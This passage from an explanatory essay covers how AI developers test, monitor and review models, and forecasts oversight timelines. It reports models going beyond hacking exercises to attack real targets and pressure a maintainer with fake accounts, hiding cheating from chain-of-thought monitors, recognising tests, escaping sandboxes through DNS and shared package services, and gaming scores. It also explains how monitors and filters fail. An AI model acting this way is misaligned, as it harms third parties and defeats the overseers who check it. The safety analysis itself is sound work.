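Control of MCP is also unusually concentrated. Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation in December 2025, but two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over it, and eight companies hold nearly all the seats on the foundation's board. Bucknall and colleagues question whether so few people should control something that may become basic infrastructure. This concentration could help security, however, since HTTPS spread fastest once a handful of browser makers pushed for it. For example, the maintainers could make the official toolkits warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. They also suggest free tools that check servers automatically and a requirement that government agencies use only verified servers.

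Such measures can spread only protections that already exist, as HTTPS did before Let's Encrypt, and prompt injection still has no remedy that leaves a general-purpose agent as useful as before. Bucknall and colleagues see an important difference from older internet problems. People fall for fraud about as easily as they always have, but companies replace AI models every few months, so agents could become much harder to fool, or develop weaknesses that nobody has tested for.

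## Testing, monitoring and understanding AI models

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, but they don't show how its model will behave inside those limits. Developers try to find that out in four main ways:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Test tasks, each usually run many times | Scores and a record of what the model did |
| Monitor | What users ask, and what the model writes and does | An alarm, or a blocked answer or action |
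| Interpretability | The numbers inside the model while it works | An estimate of which concepts the model is using |
| Outside review | The developer's evidence, sometimes with access to the model | A judgement of the risk, usually published |

These tools look for two kinds of danger. The first is misuse, where a person gets the model to help with something harmful, such as making a weapon. Testers can check for this fairly directly by asking for harmful help and seeing whether the model gives it. The second is misalignment, where the model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This is harder to check for because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, a problem that doesn't arise when analysing a C program.

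### Training from human feedback, a tool from before ChatGPT

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an important method for training an AI system from people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the system then learns to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

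OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the invention lag was −5 years and the protection lag was zero. The method also made models much more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, as Google had for adopting Rust. But it rewards whatever answers people prefer, including those that only seem right, and developers can't use it to learn what a model will do when nobody is rating it.

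### Evaluations before release

In a typical evaluation, testers ask a model to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They run the task many times and count the successes. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, outside testers used broadly this method to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources. That July, according to a UK government guide, leading companies committed to evaluations and to red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model.

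Evaluations matter more when a company has decided in advance what it will do about the results. OpenAI (2025) dates its rules for this, the Preparedness Framework, to December 2023. Under a later version, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability. A model at the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

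OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before release. Such evaluations are now routine at the leading developers, and some laws touch on them. OpenAI has published a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

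A model can pass many tests and still fail often in use. If it passes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 1,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.3%, so a model that handles a million similar tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

Models also become too capable for their tests to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate research had "saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show the limits of their abilities.

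A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that bad behaviour is also hard to interpret. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

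To check whether the model had attacked because it thought the scenario was a simulation, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so asking it about ethics would have been a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or only better at recognising tests.

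### Monitors of outputs and actions

Monitors run while people are using the model or afterwards on stored records. The simplest kind is a classifier, usually a smaller model that scores each request or answer and blocks it if the score is too high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists classifiers and user monitoring among its members' defences. These filters came early. OpenAI offered developers a free one in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT.

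Developers later also began to monitor models for misalignment. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a second model can check this reasoning for signs of misalignment. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that such a monitor had caught a model planning to cheat on programming tasks. But when they penalised the model during training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought and often kept cheating.

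A developer who wants to keep this monitor useful therefore has to avoid grading the reasoning, but accidental grading is easy. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists lapses the company disclosed, including exposing its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure and letting agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring.

Serious incidents are hard to find because they are so rare among ordinary records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in July 2026 by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The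 search missed another set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for an outside reviewer. That set contained a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000 would raise about 48,000 false alarms for those four real cases. Coverity's users gave up on a tool when about 30% of its warnings were false. Using Claude as the reviewer makes such numbers manageable, but Claude may miss problems if it has the same blind spots as the model under review.

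A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, because developers hope to see no alerts. The same blogger's commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a gap in one of the company's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that went unnoticed for eleven months.

### OpenAI's pauses and its new controls

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own hacking tests, a research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they left one another messages as files in a service that stored software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. The response began on 5 July,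 the day after the service became unstable and stopped.

In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons.

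On 20 September another research model reached the internet while practising search tasks. It exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's directory of names, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent places.

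The monitor had worked quickly, but people had been slow to act on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the Control Room, a system that addresses this weakness. According to 日本時事新聞, the Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too. Research jobs also halt automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

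These controls are strongest during research, where OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone. Once employees use a model for work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then has to rely more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, which is harder to measure than whether a connection is blocked.

The company also wants better arguments for why a training run is safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce similar documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as an aircraft maker's would be hard,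 because new abilities can emerge with each stronger model.

### Reading a model's internal workings

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and works on those. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers stand for. One simple method is a probe. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and dishonest statements and look for a weighted sum that separates the two. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one held only 2, −1 and 3, and the probe's weights were 0.5, 0 and 1:

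score = 0.5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 4

If scores above 3 usually went with dishonest statements, the probe would flag any statement that scored that high. It might still be wrong, because it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the examples, such as a nervous tone.

In May 2024 Anthropic published a map of millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. When the researchers strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing the bridge into unrelated answers. This was good evidence that they had found something the model used, but it didn't show that they had found everything. Researchers had been studying image-recognition networks in related ways long before ChatGPT.

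In 2025, the method became part of testing before release. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind singles out Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote during misalignment tests that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal concepts linked to that suspicion, which an evaluator who saw only the model's answers could not have done, and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good scores had depended partly on recognising tests.

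Progress towards explaining a whole model has been slower. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers in the field could not yet do. Nanda, a co-author, has since moved to narrower goals, and his team now looks for tasks on today's models where it can measure whether a method helps.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team says that the team's tools already feed monitors the company runs in production, but that they cannot yet serve as a primary line of defence. Interpretability took about two and a half years to go from a first map of a model in public use to some production monitoring.

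### Outside review

With all these tools, the developer judges its own product. Outsiders had tested models since GPT-4, but reviewing a developer's whole argument about risk is newer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a trial run that Anthropic published in October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other private material.

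More reviews followed. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment of the agents they used internally. Three of METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims in 2026 came out in much the same way:

| Review | Subject | On the conclusion | On the evidence |
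|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate to establish this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, as of July 2026 | Best guess was that the risk was low | Far from adequate for ruling misalignment out |
| November 2026 | Automated research, with July's models | Agreed that the risk was low | Models had plausibly passed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

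Some of the faults METR (2026) found in its May review were elementary. A staff survey had a small sample and vague questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR had much greater access to the company's data for its November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

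The October review covers the hardest question, whether models have severe hidden misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this is very unlikely because earlier models had not shown it, experiments with training methods designed to cause trouble suggested that it was somewhat unlikely, and the company's own tests of the models pointed the same way. The report adds that if some models were misaligned in particular situations, monitoring and sandboxes would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in this argument. Models might hide stronger abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

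Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

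This disagreement matters more than the shared rating of "low". If Anthropic is right about its safeguards, they may keep working on stronger models, but if the reviewers are right, each stronger model removes some of the reason for thinking the risk is low. The review was fairly light, though. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the company's records.

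Anthropic had the right to veto that review but did not redact any of it. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that from October six METR staff members had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could no longer veto publication of their analysis, though it could still remove confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

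Critics doubt that such a reviewer can restrain a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify many of them under the rules for accountants. METR's criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but not what would happen if it advised the company to stop a profitable release.

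Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. A more independent reviewer would face this problem too. Cotra argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. Anthropic's redactions in November show how far a company's commercial interests can conflict with publishing such evidence.

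Governments have begun to push for more outside review but have so far not required it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce timetables for technical controls by that date, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

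### Why the five dates fit these tools badly

If the paradigm arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, the dates for these tools look impressive. The table gives the first known use on a leading model in place of the first working tool:

| Tool | Proposed | First use on a leading model | Available to outsiders | In general use by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback (history) | 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | 2019 | Yes, since ChatGPT opened |
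| Evaluations for dangerous abilities | By 2022 | GPT-4, by March 2023 | 2024, with a free toolkit from the UK institute | At leading developers |
| Filters on requests and answers | Before chatbots | GPT-3, by 2021 | 2022 | In major products |
| Monitors of agents' reasoning and actions | By 2023 | By March 2025 | No clear date | Inside some leading developers |
| Interpretability | Before chatbots | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 2024, for some open models | No, though Anthropic uses it in production |
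| Outside review | By 2020 | GPT-4, by March 2023 | Only if the developer agrees | No, but six companies have promised auditors |

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the danger in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Most of these tools reached leading models within about two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the first stack canary came 24 years after C.

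But the definition of invention lag requires a tool that works, not just one that is in use. Cowan's group could test StackGuard on a collection of known attacks. Developers can test a filter for weapons questions in much the same way, so the dates make reasonable sense for misuse. They have no such collection for hidden misalignment, so when a monitor finds nothing, either the model is safe or the monitor has missed something. Cotra adds that good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

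Researchers can partly get around this by building faulty models on purpose. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The organisers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves. But an objective that a model acquired during ordinary training might be hidden in ways nobody has thought to build into a test model.

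## How far the history applies to AI oversight timelines

If work on a new tool for overseeing AI models begins in December 2026, forecasts based on the earlier histories differ by up to 14 years on when it might be ready.

### Three forecasts

The table uses three maturation times. The first two are Redwine and Riddle's averages, 17 years for a new idea and 7.5 years for a tool that already works in a laboratory. The third, three years, is only an assumption about how fast the work might go if AI did much of it. The last two columns count the models that one leading developer would release during each period.

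| Time to mature | Tool ready | New models, if one comes every three months | New models, if one comes every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | December 2043 | 68 | 17 |
| 7.5 years | June 2034 | 30 | 7 |
| 3 years | December 2029 | 12 | 3 |

Three months is a realistic interval between model releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos about two months later, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But many releases are modest improvements, and a tool built for one model may work on the next. The yearly column assumes that only one release in four makes older tools unreliable, but nobody has measured that share.

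Cutting 17 years to three would take a very large speed-up. If AI can't shorten two of those years, perhaps because companies need that long to trust a new tool, the other 15 have to shrink to one. If AI can't shorten three of them, no speed-up of the other 14 would be enough.

Some existing tools are old enough to test the forecasts. Training from human feedback took five years to go from a 2017 paper to ChatGPT. Interpretability took two and a half years to go from the first map of a model in public use to some production monitoring, although the research began much earlier. Prompt injection still has no dependable remedy. It was named in September 2022, so the three-year forecast would have put a remedy no later than September 2025. The 7.5-year forecast runs until March 2030.

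A timeline of three to five years therefore looks reasonable for tools whose results developers can easily check. The historical record doesn't support so short a timeline when developers can't easily check the results, as with hidden misalignment.

### What could make AI slower to protect

A static analyser can check that a function releases its lock because a programmer can state the rule exactly. AI developers publish documents about how they want their models to behave, but these are in ordinary language, and no program can check a model against them with the same certainty. Williams-King and colleagues recommend formal methods, such as mathematical proof, for any system whose failure would be catastrophic. They cite a 400,000-line NASA program on which the agency spent about $30 million a year to achieve 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total. Ordinary professional code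 of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. But a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody can yet state precisely what it means for a model to have no harmful aims.

AI models also change more than C programs do. Stack canaries still work on programs compiled today because functions still keep return addresses on the stack. A probe trained on one model's activations generally has to be retrained for the next model, whose activations encode information differently.

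Developers add most safety training after a model has learned from a huge amount of text. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to retrofitting security, and they describe models that refused a harmful request in plain English but answered it when it was written in another language or in base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Developers can train a model to refuse each version they find, but they can't list every way of asking.

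A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cited new evidence that models could often do this. People who study malicious software face a similar problem when they run a suspicious program in a virtual machine. Many such programs look for signs of a virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and behave harmlessly if they find any. Some ransomware from Russian groups also does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. Analysts can find these checks by reading the program's instructions. To do the same with an AI model, researchers have to rely on interpretability, which can't yet explain a whole model.

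### What could make AI faster to protect

A few companies run most of the leading models on their own servers. When one of them improves a filter, it can protect all its users the same day, including those who would never install an update. By contrast, the flaw in phf led to break-ins for more than two years after a fix existed. This control should shorten the adoption lag, but it doesn't speed up the invention of new tools. Developers also can't change copies of models that people have downloaded.

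Governments also became involved sooner. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. After the Morris worm in 1988, the main official response that Bommasani and colleagues describe was to prosecute Morris, who received probation, a fine and community service. The flaws the worm had exploited remained. But early government action can fail, as the Orange Book did when few companies built the highly secure systems it described.

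### AI systems as safety researchers

The largest possible speed-up would come from AI systems that build the tools themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The teams tried to reduce one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. The agents shared their results and could work for up to 48 hours.

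The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model scored 40% on a safety test before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score:

(70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5

Each fault had three to five tests, and the program combined their results with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by working only on the easiest test. For two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the results. Closing 0.9 of one gap and 0.1 of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while closing half of each gives 0.5.

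For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some of those probably scored well by luck, though being able to make so many attempts is a real advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

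Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from these attempts. They warn that an agent that tried harder to get a high score might be harder to catch.

They also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already had some safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a model can help make a slightly stronger one safer, at least against faults people already know how to measure.

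*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving. Some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals for safety experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance.

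Other tests had mixed results. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the best model beat an expert baseline at designing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of researchers in four areas of computing and found that the AI agents fell well short. They were weakest at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. AI may therefore make a three-year schedule possible for faults that researchers can measure, but people still have to find many of the others.

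### When new models arrive faster too

AI also helps developers build stronger models. METR's main estimate in November 2026 was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8; Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff had spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees.

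The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

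Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met only if the company observes or expects that pace and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

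Cotra also calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, though he allows that bottlenecks may appear or the estimates may be wrong. If these extrapolations are right, even a tool that takes three years will arrive too late.

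The assumed pace of AI progress makes a large difference. *METR Time Horizons* describes how the estimated doubling time for the length of AI's coding tasks fell from seven months to about three and a half. Starting from one-hour tasks, three years of growth at the slower rate would give tasks of about 35 hours, or roughly a working week. The faster rate would give about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks. A monitor designed for one-hour tasks might cope with 35-hour tasks but would probably need redesigning for 1,250-hour tasks.

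A simple formula combines the two kinds of acceleration. Let *m* be the time a tool takes to mature at the current pace, and *g* the current interval between models. If AI development becomes *k* times as fast and tool-building *s* times as fast, then

new models before the tool is ready = (*m* / *g*) × (*k* / *s*)

With *m* at 7.5 years and *g* at three months, the results are:

| Speed of AI development (*k*) | Speed of tool-building (*s*) | New models before the tool is ready |
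|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 |

Doubling both speeds makes the tool arrive nearly four years sooner, but the developer still releases 30 models before then. Chen and colleagues fear that safety research will speed up less than the rest. Their agents got a result after about half an hour of training, but some serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Researchers studying such faults would have to wait longer for each result, while feedback on a model's abilities is easier to get.

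### Speeding up protection and slowing down risk

Differential technology development is a proposal to change the ratio *k*/*s* deliberately by speeding up protective technologies, slowing down risky ones, or both, so that protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the idea in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it as a principle for public policy in 2022.

StackGuard shows how little effort the first part can take. If somebody had funded those few days of work soon after the Morris worm, C programmers could have had canaries years before attacks became common, without anyone having to slow the spread of C.

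Many technologies are both protective and risky, which complicates the proposal. Training from human feedback, for example, made models both easier to control and easier to sell. Agents that can improve safety training can probably improve other kinds of training too. The proposal can still work, because a technology can speed up safety work and AI development by different amounts. If a research tool made safety work 50% faster and AI development 10% faster, the number of models in the table would fall from 30 to 22. But people would have to estimate those percentages in advance, and a company has an incentive to describe its research as protective.

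Better protection may also encourage companies to take more risk. A good monitor might lead a developer to release a stronger model sooner, so *k* would rise along with *s*.

Slowing down is harder still, because a company that does it alone may lose customers to its rivals. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that he did so while METR was studying the company's acceleration. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn show that a company can stop some work on its own, but each lasted only about two weeks. Companies can fund more protective research without an agreement between rivals, so this is the more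 practical half of the proposal.

### The dispute over lessons from security

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet's history to argue that governments should act on AI early. Engineers designed the internet's protocols for its first users, a small community who trusted one another. Researchers warned about weak security in the 1970s, but officials mostly responded to individual incidents. By 2002, according to their report, the flaws had become "locked in". The report therefore recommends assessing risks early, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators better access, and collecting reports of harm after a model's release.

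Some of the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The report estimates that poor internet security costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but it also gives consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. "Locked in" is also too strong, since encryption eventually spread to nearly all web browsing. The histories better support the claim that early mistakes are expensive to correct.

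Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep getting past models' safety training until developers design models for safety from the beginning, much as Rust prevents errors that C programmers had tried for decades to patch. But Rust was a working alternative that companies could adopt, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose model that offers comparable guarantees and is as capable as the leading ones.

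Others think the comparison with security is misleading. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that security engineers face intelligent opponents who already exist, whereas AI developers may be able to train a model that never becomes an opponent. If so, the history of attacks on C makes misalignment look harder to prevent than it is. The comparison may also be too reassuring. Software engineers usually learned from attacks and tried again, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that people might not survive their first failure to control a sufficiently powerful system.

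The history is thus a better guide to misuse and prompt injection than to misalignment, because the first two involve human attackers and usually give defenders another try after a failure. Even there the comparison is imperfect, since Bucknall and colleagues note that publicly funded researchers developed the internet over decades, while private companies produced the main agent protocols in months.

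### Defaults, free tools, mandates and liability

Four measures that helped protect earlier software have counterparts in AI:

| Measure | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Canaries in Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Filters and monitors that a developer runs for all its users | Users can remove them from downloaded models |
| Free tools | Let's Encrypt | The UK institute's testing toolkit and Petri, an open-source program for auditing models | They find only what testers look for |
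| Mandates | The US order that federal websites support HTTPS | Transparency laws in California and the European Union | Inspectors need something they can verify |
| Liability | US banks that had to disprove customers' fraud claims | Negligence claims in court | A catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth |

Defaults are the easiest to copy because developers already control what runs on their servers. Free tools help outsiders and small companies most, because the leading developers can afford to build their own.

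The HTTPS order worked partly because anyone could check whether a website used encryption. A law could similarly require developers to monitor their agents, keep records and report serious incidents, and an inspector could confirm that they did. A law requiring models to have no hidden aims would be much harder to enforce, because the inspector would have no reliable test for them.

Bommasani and colleagues explain that where specific rules are missing, courts apply existing ones, such as the law on negligence, so they can hold an AI developer liable without waiting for a new law. The threat of a lawsuit could make a company more careful about ordinary harms, as it apparently did with American banks, but it works less well for the largest risks. Even if fully liable, a company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, and other people would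 bear the rest.
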